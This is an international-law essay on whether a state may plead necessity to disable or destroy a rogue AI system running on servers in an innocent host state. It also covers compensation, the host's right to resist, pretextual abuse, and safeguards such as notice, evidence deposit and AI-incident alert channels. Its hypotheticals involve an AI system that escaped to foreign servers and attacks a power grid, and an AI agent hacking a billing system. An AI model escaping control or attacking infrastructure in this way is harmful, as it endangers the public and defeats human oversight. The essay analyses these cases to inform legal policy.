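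Norway's position on necessity helps A most, but Norway has also said that digital sabotage of a state's banking system may amount to force if it causes widespread economic harm. If the occupied machines also processed most of H's card payments, A could face the argument that it had used force. Buchan thinks this argument stretches Article 2(4) too far, because that rule is about violence and other rules deal with economic harm. A government that adopts a broad definition of force to protect its own networks also reduces what it can do abroad under a plea of necessity.

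**Cutting the power or cables** affects every customer in the building, and perhaps the surrounding district. It may also fail, since data centres usually have backup generators. But the ranking is not strict. Interrupting a network connection for ten minutes is milder than wiping a disk, because the machines work again afterwards. Severing a cable damages property, and cutting the electricity to a whole district could put lives at risk.

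Suppose six technicians and an armed escort enter H at night, unplug the machines in the data centre and leave without hurting anyone. Some commentators would call this force even if nobody fired a shot. They cite the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which includes keeping troops in a country in breach of the terms on which it admitted them. Buchan replies that the definition concerns the Security Council's powers over aggression, and that states do not treat flights by military aircraft into foreign airspace as force. In 1960 the Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn an American U-2 spy flight as aggression. The vote is fairly weak evidence, since the Council is a political body on which the United States has a veto. Even on Buchan's view, the raid might be an unlawful threat of force.

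A missile that hits the building is a use of force on any view, even if the AI system was the only intended target.

Commentators disagree about whether A could also use force by accident. Suppose its deletion tool, which may itself be an AI agent, spreads from the rented machines to H's ambulance dispatch system. Most commentators think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force, though they count effects it knew were virtually certain as intended. On their view, A has violated H's sovereignty but has not used force. Buchan argues that fault is irrelevant, so the damage alone could make the operation a use of force. If he is right, a software bug could prevent A from relying on necessity to excuse an otherwise defensible operation.

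### Why necessity does not reach force

Under Article 26, none of the six circumstances precluding wrongfulness applies to the breach of a peremptory norm. Schaller concludes in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that necessity provides no legal basis for military action, because the ban on force is a peremptory norm. Any exception must come from the rules on force themselves, such as the right of self-defence or the Security Council's power to authorise force.

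The commentary to Article 25 supports this conclusion for a different reason. Necessity does not cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and the rules on force contain their own exceptions for emergencies. If a state could bomb a data centre out of necessity, the Charter's requirement of an armed attack would lose much of its effect.

However, the Commission's list of clearly recognised peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression but does not mention lesser uses of force. If the peremptory norm covers only aggression, Article 26 does not rule out a plea of necessity for a minor use of force.

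In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980), Ago argued that it would be going too far to exclude the plea of necessity in every case of force short of aggression, because a state could then not enter its neighbour's territory to remove a fire hazard that threatened its own. But at the same meeting he said that members had agreed necessity could never justify armed force. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless crossing a border to remove a fire hazard is not armed force.

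Practice does not settle whether necessity can cover force. Belgium invoked necessity when it intervened militarily in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the intervention in those terms. Schaller notes that the Tallinn Manual 2.0 also leaves the question open.

### The case for forcible necessity

Vidmar argues that governments claiming self-defence for some military operations are really pleading necessity. In 2004 the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by another state. An armed group has no territory of its own in international law, so a state that pursues it abroad uses force on another state's territory. Some governments and writers reply that such an operation is directed at the group and not at the host state. For Vidmar, this confuses a state with its government, since a missile that lands in the host state is force against that state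 even if no official is nearby.

Vidmar concludes that such an operation is illegal, but the attacked state may be able to plead necessity as an excuse afterwards, at least if the host was unable to stop the group. The essay compares this to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which the international lawyer Antonio Cassese thought was ethically justified but illegal under international law.

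A host state might prefer this approach to a broad right of self-defence. In a longer paper, Vidmar argues that an excused use of force is still wrongful, so it cannot count as practice towards a new customary right that would make later emergency strikes lawful.

Article 26, which the essay does not discuss, is a problem for Vidmar's argument. According to the Commission's commentary, necessity cannot "excuse" the breach of a peremptory norm, so calling the plea an excuse does not avoid the rule. The argument would work only if the ban on lesser uses of force is not peremptory, or if the Commission was wrong.

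### A missile and a raid

Suppose the host state, H, has spent two days trying to disconnect the system, which controls the data centre's doors and power supply. State A's grid will fail at midnight, and A wants to destroy the building. Under Vidmar's approach, A would not have to argue that software can commit an armed attack.

But A would still have to meet the conditions of Article 25. It would need to explain why nobody could cut the fibre-optic cables outside the building. If eleven technicians were trapped inside, a strike would probably also seriously impair an essential interest of H, since the safety of civilians is among the interests for which states have invoked the plea. A strike on an empty building in a desert would avoid that problem, but a host that had tried everything else would probably agree to it, and then A would not need the plea.

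Vidmar's view would therefore help A only in narrow cases, such as when H cannot stop the system and refuses outside help. It gives A hardly any support against a host that does not yet know about the system, because nobody knows whether that host can deal with it.

The raid is a harder case for the prevailing view. Technicians with an armed escort who unplug a rack may do less damage than a remote operation that wipes it, and it would be odd if necessity could cover the more destructive act but not the milder one. A narrow definition of force like Buchan's largely solves this problem. Under that definition, a raid that causes no injury or serious damage breaches H's sovereignty without counting as force, so necessity could cover it, while a missile strike remains excluded. Ago's example of the fire hazard also fits this solution.

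Even so, A should be reluctant to send armed people. If H's police arrive and mistake the escort for an invasion, a quiet entry could become a gunfight. A would also have to explain why the technicians could not have asked for access.

### When the danger ends

Under Article 27, A must respect H's territory again "to the extent" that the danger has ended. If A's engineers have secured most substations by morning, A may still have grounds to keep twelve command servers offline, but not the other three hundred machines.

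To comply fully, A must remove its own software, close the accounts it opened and give up control of the machines. A's intelligence service may want to keep hidden access in case the system returns, but A would need H's consent, because the mere possibility of a return is not an imminent peril.

In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration, France was found in breach even over the officer whose removal from Hao was justified by distress, because it did not send him back once the medical emergency was over. A state that invokes necessity must likewise resume complying with its obligations once the necessity ends.

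A can let a suspended server restart, but it cannot restore a wiped database that has no backup, and someone has to bear that loss.

### Who pays for the damage?

Article 27 leaves open whether A must compensate H for "any material loss". Such compensation would be narrower than the reparation a state owes for a wrongful act. H could ask for the cost of replacing equipment and restoring data, but probably not for the affront to its sovereignty.

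The case for payment is strongest if H is innocent, because H did nothing to cause the loss, while A chose the operation and received most of the benefit. If H had ignored repeated warnings, A could argue that H's neglect contributed to the loss.

Earlier cases give some support for payment. In one, the umpire held that Venezuela had lawfully cancelled a French company's concessions but that the company was entitled to compensation. When Hungary pleaded necessity over the Danube dams, it accepted that a successful plea would not release it from its duty to compensate its partner, but this was Hungary's own acknowledgment, not a ruling by the ICJ.

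Whether A has a legal duty to pay remains disputed. Ago told the International Law Commission that full compensation might be due in some cases and none in others, and that an arbitral tribunal or conciliation commission could settle the amount. Lahmann reports that Britain raised a concern during the drafting that a state may owe nothing if necessity makes its act lawful. Treating necessity as an excuse would avoid that problem, but the Commission instead left the state invoking it to reach an agreement with the affected states.

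A and H would also have to agree on what counts as a loss. Suppose A wipes 400 servers, and the hosting company spends $3 million on repairs and loses $2 million in business. The repairs look like material loss, and the lost business probably does too. A might reply that the AI system had broken into half of the machines and that their owners would have had to wipe them anyway. That is a fair reason to reduce the compensation, but it does not apply to an innocent customer's database on a rented machine.

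Customers in other countries might also lose data. Christopher Pinto, who chaired the 1980 meeting, said the position of third states harmed by an act of necessity needed further thought. The commentary to Article 27 refers to any state "directly affected", which could include those third states. If D broke an obligation to A by letting the system escape, A might recover some of these costs from D. H should not have to wait for that dispute to end, since it had no part in it.

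After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, states adopted a convention on oil-pollution emergencies at sea. Schaller notes that it includes provisions on compensation. H has no similar treaty to rely on for damage to servers.

### May the host resist?

When A's engineers enter the data centre's network, H's security staff will see an intruder and may not know who it is or what it wants. H may lock the intruder's accounts, repair the flaw it used or disconnect the building. These actions take place on H's own territory and breach no obligation to A.

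This remains true even if A's plea is valid, because necessity gives A no right to the servers. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no equivalent of the criminal law idea that nobody may resist a justified act. A might borrow that idea, but only if necessity is a justification rather than just an excuse.

However, if H locks A out but leaves the AI system running, H may lose its blameless status and become open to countermeasures. H would do better to lock A out and disconnect the machines itself, because A would then also have no ground for going back in.

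If A sends people, H's police may arrest them, subject to any immunity they have. H should be careful about using force against an intruder who may have a lawful reason to be there. In 1946 Yugoslavia twice attacked American military aircraft that had entered its airspace without permission. The United States said the crews were escaping extreme danger. Yugoslavia doubted this because such flights were frequent, but Marshal Tito then forbade firing on unauthorised aircraft. Yugoslavia expected the United States to prevent further such flights except in emergencies or bad weather.

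A missile strike, however, could amount to an armed attack, which would give H a right of self-defence.

Countermeasures are harder to justify than blocking, because H would be breaching one of its own obligations to A. In the 1980 debate, the Soviet member Nikolai Ushakov worried that one state would act out of necessity, its victim would take countermeasures, and the first state would respond in turn. Ago answered that the victim's response would not be a true countermeasure if the necessity plea was valid, because the first act would not be wrongful. The British member, Francis Vallat, agreed that the victim could not take countermeasures, but thought it might still be entitled to compensation.

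Both answers treat necessity as a justification. If it is only an excuse, the result depends on how much of A's responsibility it removes. Ushakov suggested treating necessity as an extenuating circumstance, which would leave A partly responsible and give H a better argument for countermeasures. Vidmar's essay does not settle the point, because it refers in one place to releasing a state from responsibility and in another to mitigating it.

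| What H does | A's plea succeeds as a justification | A's plea succeeds as an excuse | A's plea fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks or expels the intruder within H | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Takes countermeasures | Unlawful | Doubtful | Lawful if H meets the conditions |
| Asks for money | Perhaps, for material loss | Perhaps, with a stronger argument | Yes, as part of full reparation |
| Asks A to acknowledge a wrong | No legal basis | Some basis | Entitled to it |

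H may have to choose its response before anyone knows whether A's plea is valid. Most of the evidence about the attack on the grid is in A, so H's government could easily misjudge the plea. H should therefore ask A for that evidence before it takes countermeasures. In the meantime, H can use retorsion, such as ending voluntary cooperation with A's security services.

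## Why is the plea so open to abuse here, and what could limit that?

When A pleads necessity against a blameless host, its case rests on its own account of a danger to its grid, which H may be unable to check. If A took countermeasures instead, it would be accusing H of a wrong, and H could answer the accusation. A plea of necessity accuses H of nothing, so H cannot answer it by proving that its government behaved perfectly.

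A can also decide to act within hours, while a court may take years to rule on whether A was right. Britain swept the Corfu Channel for mines in November 1946, and the ICJ ruled on the operation in April 1949. Hungary stopped work on the Danube dams in 1989, and the judgment came in 1997. A data centre offline for that long will have lost its customers, even if the host state wins the case.

### A rival's data centre

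Suppose H is A's main competitor in AI, and a company in H is three weeks from finishing a new model on 2,500 servers. One night, A's cyber unit wipes the disks and corrupts the software the servers need to start. A few hours later, A's government announces that a rogue AI system on the servers was about to black out A's capital. It says there was no time to call anyone and that the supporting intelligence is secret.

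The whole story may be false, but it follows Article 25 closely, with an essential interest, an imminent peril and no alternative. H's government will deny that any rogue system was there, but the denial carries little weight because a host that had failed to notice such a system would deny it too.

An outsider who wanted to test A's story would need these facts:

| Question | Evidence | Who controls it |
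|---|---|---|
| Was A's grid in danger that night? | Substation logs and staff reports | A and its grid operator |
| Did hostile commands come from this building? | Traffic records at both ends and along the route | A, the hosting company in H, and network operators in between |
| Was a rogue system running there? | Disks, memory and customer accounts | The hosting company, until A wipes the machines |
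| Which model was it? | The developer's own copy and test results | A company in D |
| Could A have protected the grid at home? | The engineers' options and the time each needed | A and its grid operator |
| When did A start planning? | Orders, and the date A first entered the machines | A |

If there was no rogue system, the disks would be the best evidence of that, but A's operation destroys them. Backups and billing records may survive, but H has good reasons not to open them to foreign inspectors, who would also see the company's unfinished model and its customers' data. A could present H's reluctance as a sign of guilt.

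The most damaging fact for A could be the date it started planning. If A had broken into the machines two months earlier, when nothing threatened its grid, few people would believe its claim of a sudden emergency. Traces of that entry might survive in network records outside the building.

A more likely abuse begins with a real incident. Suppose an AI agent on four rented servers in the building has broken into the billing system of one of A's power companies. A could block the traffic or ask the hosting company to cut off the customer. Instead it wipes all 2,500 servers and describes the break-in as the first stage of an attack on the grid. Every log that A publishes is genuine, so the pretext shows only when someone compares the danger with the response. A wiped 2,500 servers to stop an agent running on four, and a billing system does not control substations. H and other governments can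 make that comparison quickly, without secret intelligence.

### The critics' warnings

In the United Nations' *State responsibility*, a collection of governments' views on the draft articles, Britain warned in 1998 that a necessity defence would be "open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations". Its main objection was that a state could depart from its obligations based on its own judgment of what was necessary and which interests were essential. Britain was willing to consider a narrow rule for environmental emergencies that immediately threaten a state's territory, but not to use it as a basis for anything wider. Such a rule suits an oil slick because other governments can see it from the air, whereas they cannot see the commands that an AI system sends to a substation.

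H's main protection is the rule that A must not seriously impair H's essential interests. According to *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, Robert Sloane traces this rule to national criminal law and is sceptical about transferring it to states by analogy. One weakness of the analogy is that A may never face a judge. A hiker who breaks into a mountain hut to survive a storm can expect a judge to weigh the broken door against the hiker's life, but A may be the only one to weigh its interests against H's. Schaller adds that doubt about the rule's legal status makes it easier for states to act without properly assessing the harm to others.

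Schaller also thinks that computer networks make abuse more dangerous, because incidents happen fast and their sources are hard to identify. He sees an extremely high potential for escalation if governments used necessity as a pretext for interfering with foreign infrastructure. The word "essential" gives governments some room for such pretexts. The Tallinn Manual's experts said that a state does not settle whether its infrastructure is essential by labelling it "critical". Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States all treat communications, energy, health care, transport and water as critical, but Schaller expects China and Russia to have different preferences. A's grid and hospitals are safe examples of essential interests, but a government looking for a pretext might try to add its AI industry.

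Lahmann (2020), in *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity*, also worries about honest governments. Necessity suspends an ordinary rule during an unforeseen emergency, but attacks on critical infrastructure recur, and they are hard to trace quickly because of how the internet works. If states plead necessity every time, the exception gradually replaces the rule, and no state can predict when others will enter its networks. Lahmann's book chapter of the same year, *Transnational Cybersecurity, Unilateral Remedies, and the Rule of Law*, concludes that necessity cannot be a stable legal basis for frequent incidents. Several intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make this argument more persuasive than it was in 2020.

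Some governments have planned for repeated use. A 2017 Swiss law lets the Federal Intelligence Service, with approval from the Federal Council (the country's government), enter foreign computers used to attack critical infrastructure in Switzerland. Germany's interior ministry developed a five-stage model whose last resort was physically destroying servers. A state may need standing powers to act well in a crisis, but its operations look less exceptional as they become more routine.

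Lahmann also points out that a government needs secret ways into other people's machines. It therefore has a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of reporting them to the maker, which leaves everyone less secure. An AI system could find the same flaws. If A had kept a flaw secret and the system used it to enter A's grid, H could argue that A had contributed to its own emergency.

### Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters

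The ICJ dealt with a powerful state's operation on another state's territory in the second half of *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). According to the judgment, Britain told Albania after the explosions of October 1946 that it would shortly sweep the channel. Albania refused consent to any sweep inside its territorial waters, in a reply that reached London on 31 October. Britain went ahead on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. It asked a French naval officer, Commander Mestre, to observe, and he was present on the second day.

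Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove them. It first called this a new form of intervention, then self-protection or self-help. The Court rejected both arguments. It saw the alleged right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force" that had led to serious abuses in the past. In the form Britain proposed, such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". A right to disable an advanced AI system abroad would also be largely reserved for powerful states, since few governments have the engineers to do it.

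The judgment does not decide A's case, because Britain did not plead necessity and was trying to collect evidence, not to save lives. But it helps H. Albania was at fault, because it knew about the mines and warned nobody. The Court treated Albania's inaction after the explosions and its slow diplomatic replies as extenuating circumstances, and still held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. A host that has done nothing wrong should have at least as much protection.

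Britain also gave notice, waited for an answer and brought a foreign witness. These steps, which a government with something to hide would avoid, did not make the sweep lawful, but they made the facts easier to establish.

The ICJ (1949) gave Albania one remedy for the sweep, a declaration that Britain had violated its rights. Britain still benefited from the operation, because the Court used the mines as evidence in holding Albania responsible for the explosions. H could ask for more than a declaration, since wiping its servers would cause material damage. But a government that expects to gain years on a competitor might be willing to pay for the damage and lose a court case later.

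### Do the conditions stop a dishonest state?

Defenders of the plea answer that its conditions are cumulative, so a false claim can fail on any one of them. The court record supports them. Guinea once pleaded necessity for extending its customs laws to waters beyond its territorial sea, to protect its tax revenue from fuel sold to fishing boats. As Lahmann recounts, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that this could not be the only means of protecting that revenue. In 2020 an investment tribunal considered whether inaction by Madagascar's police had been the "only way" to deal with a situation. It thought the idea was baseless on its face.

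But a tribunal could reject these claims only because it had jurisdiction. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance or for the particular case. Britain and Albania agreed to take their dispute to the court, and so did Hungary and Slovakia. A government that had invented an emergency would be unlikely to agree. The ICJ never ruled on Canada's seizure of a Spanish fishing vessel because Canada had excluded such disputes from the jurisdiction it accepted.

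Without a court to test the plea, a dishonest government can write its public statement to fit the list of conditions. Other governments can still use the list to ask precise questions, such as why A's engineers could not run the substations by hand, and everyone can see if A has never explained this.

The ICJ also held in 1997 that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. Lahmann adds that outsiders, such as a court, may assess whether the peril was real. This answers Britain's objection of 1998 in principle, but if no court has jurisdiction, each government decides for itself what to believe. A's allies will probably accept A's account and H's allies will probably reject it. H can treat the operation as unlawful and take countermeasures, but H may be wrong about the law or the facts, and a weak host may not dare to act.

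Third, A must prove its case. In 1998 France wanted the article to say this, making necessity unavailable "unless the State establishes" each condition. The final text omits those words, but A would normally bear the burden anyway. This protects H in court, where A could lose the case if it refused to produce its substation logs.

Secrecy causes problems even there. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused the Court's request for its naval orders for the October voyage, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no separate conclusion from the refusal. But Britain did not have to justify that voyage as an emergency measure, so A should fare worse if it hides the evidence for its own plea.

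Outside court, the burden of proof can shift from A to H. H may have to persuade the world that the AI system was never on its machines, even though nobody has seen the system and the machines no longer work. Other governments could prevent this by treating A's operation as a breach until A shows its evidence to an independent party. This would be hard on an honest government with sensitive sources, but a government that chooses to enter another state's data centre can be expected to explain itself.

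### Would states stretch self-defence instead?

Critics of a strict approach argue that a government whose hospitals are failing will act even if its lawyers advise against it. If it can't plead necessity, it may describe the AI system's conduct as an armed attack and claim self-defence. H would then be worse off, because it would face a plea that can justify force and would lose the protection of Article 25's conditions.

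The argument about stretching self-defence does not depend on a court, so it holds up better than the others when no court has jurisdiction. It also fits the 2026 incidents, which gave governments a real danger to cite. But it assumes an honest government in a real emergency. A dishonest government can choose the plea that is easiest to fake. For a quiet operation against a rival's servers, that will usually be necessity, because A does not have to identify an attacker. The risk of stretching self-defence is therefore a good reason to keep the plea of necessity, but not to leave its use unchecked.

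Lahmann also expects necessity to be particularly relevant to smaller states, which may lack the surveillance networks needed to identify an attacker quickly. This partly weakens the complaint that the plea favours powerful states, though most small states would still need a stronger state's tools.

### Notice and alert channels

Schaller wants states that invoke necessity to have new duties, based on the 1969 convention on oil pollution at sea. The convention requires a coastal state to assess whether its response is necessary and proportionate, and to consult and notify those affected. Lahmann's article on hacking back adapts the convention's distinction between ordinary emergencies and extreme urgency. Under Lahmann's proposal, A would first inform H and the company operating the servers, so that they could stop the system. A could act alone if they proved unable or unwilling, or if the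 emergency was too urgent for notice. In 2007 Estonia traced much of a cyberattack to servers in Russia and asked Moscow for help, but Moscow ignored the request. The proposal would then have allowed Estonia to disrupt the attack on the Russian side.

Notice makes a pretext harder to use because it gives H a chance to look for the system and copy the disks. A state could get around the rule by claiming extreme urgency every time, so any state that uses the urgency exception should have to prove afterwards that it had no time to send a message.

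The United States and China have agreed on part of what such notice would need, a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' September announcements. The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council said it was for "AI incidents". The two countries also set up a dialogue that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

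Two months later, the channel was still under development, according to remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent released on 11 November and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts. The channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, so it would suit an American system that escaped to servers in China. It is less clear whether either government could use it to report a third country's model.

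*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, the title of a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), is sound advice for such lines, because officials who have exchanged routine alerts will find it easier to judge an unusual one. A line also creates a record of what A claimed and when, though the record cannot show whether the claim was true.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, involves more countries but is looser. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, it was signed by the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three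 AI Safety Priorities* lists faster sharing among President Macron's priorities at the Paris talks.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the text sets no deadlines, and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. The United States and China did not sign, so it offers little protection in their rivalry, where the temptation to use necessity as a pretext is perhaps greatest. But France, the Netherlands and Norway have all accepted that necessity can apply in cyberspace. If one of them acted against H without sharing an alert, H could cite that state's own promise to share one. H could also cite the statement in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

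The companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. If a developer in D could switch off an escaped copy, A would have another way to protect its grid, so it could not plead necessity. But such a mechanism might not work on a copy running on someone else's machines.

### Evidence, deadlines and reports

Requiring A to preserve the disks would impose little burden and do a lot to deter pretexts. A could suspend the machines without wiping them. If only wiping would work, A could first copy the disks of the machines it says the system occupied and deposit the copy, sealed, with a laboratory that both states trust. A would deposit its substation logs there too. The laboratory could report whether a rogue system had been running on the machines while keeping A's intelligence sources and H's trade secrets confidential. In a real emergency, A might have time to copy only a few machines, but even that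 would help. No general arrangement of this kind exists between states.

Academics and companies have proposed international bodies to identify who carried out cyberattacks. Lahmann would have them work after an incident, when they have time to investigate, and would let an independent arbiter decide whether the acting state had hit an uninvolved system or gone too far. If so, that state would owe compensation. States have been sceptical of such bodies. The independent assessments of AI models that Macron wants would provide useful background on what a model can do, but they would not show what it did in H that night.

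A fixed time limit would strengthen the existing rule that the plea ends when the danger does. For example, A might have 48 hours to release the machines or show new evidence that the attack was continuing. This would stop a state from turning a brief emergency into months of control over a competitor's servers, though it would not help if A had already destroyed them.

A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, but Article 25 contains no equivalent duty. A might never admit to the operation unless H discovered it. A public report within a week, listing the machines, the danger and the alternatives A had tried, would give H specific claims to challenge. It would also commit A to an account that leaked documents could later contradict.

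Schaller notes that procedural rules are usually less controversial than substantive ones, but still expects a binding agreement on them to be complex and slow to negotiate. A political code of conduct could therefore be a more practical first step. States have interests on both sides, since any of them might one day need to plead necessity or have a foreign state's engineers enter its data centres.

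### Consent given in advance

Two states could avoid the need for the plea by agreeing beforehand what each may do, as the United States and Liberia did for boarding ships at sea. Under their 2004 agreement, American officers may board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction if Liberia has not responded within two hours of acknowledging the request.

A similar treaty for servers might let A suspend listed machines for a day if H's contact point had not replied within two hours. It could forbid A to wipe data or copy it for its own use, and require A to deposit its evidence with a named laboratory. It could also give the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes, which would do more to deter pretexts than any further condition on the plea. A could then rely on H's consent only while it stayed within the agreed terms.

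Rivals are the least likely to sign such a treaty, and a weak state might sign under pressure. Written permission could also make these operations more common, an objection Lahmann anticipates. The increase would be easier to accept if every operation left evidence a court could examine.

Some emergencies may not suit rules agreed in advance. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down hijacked passenger planes, ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers even to save many others. Lahmann thinks cyber emergencies are usually closer to oil spills than to hijacked planes. That comparison fits rented servers, but less well if the same servers keep patients in H alive, so a treaty should not cover those servers.
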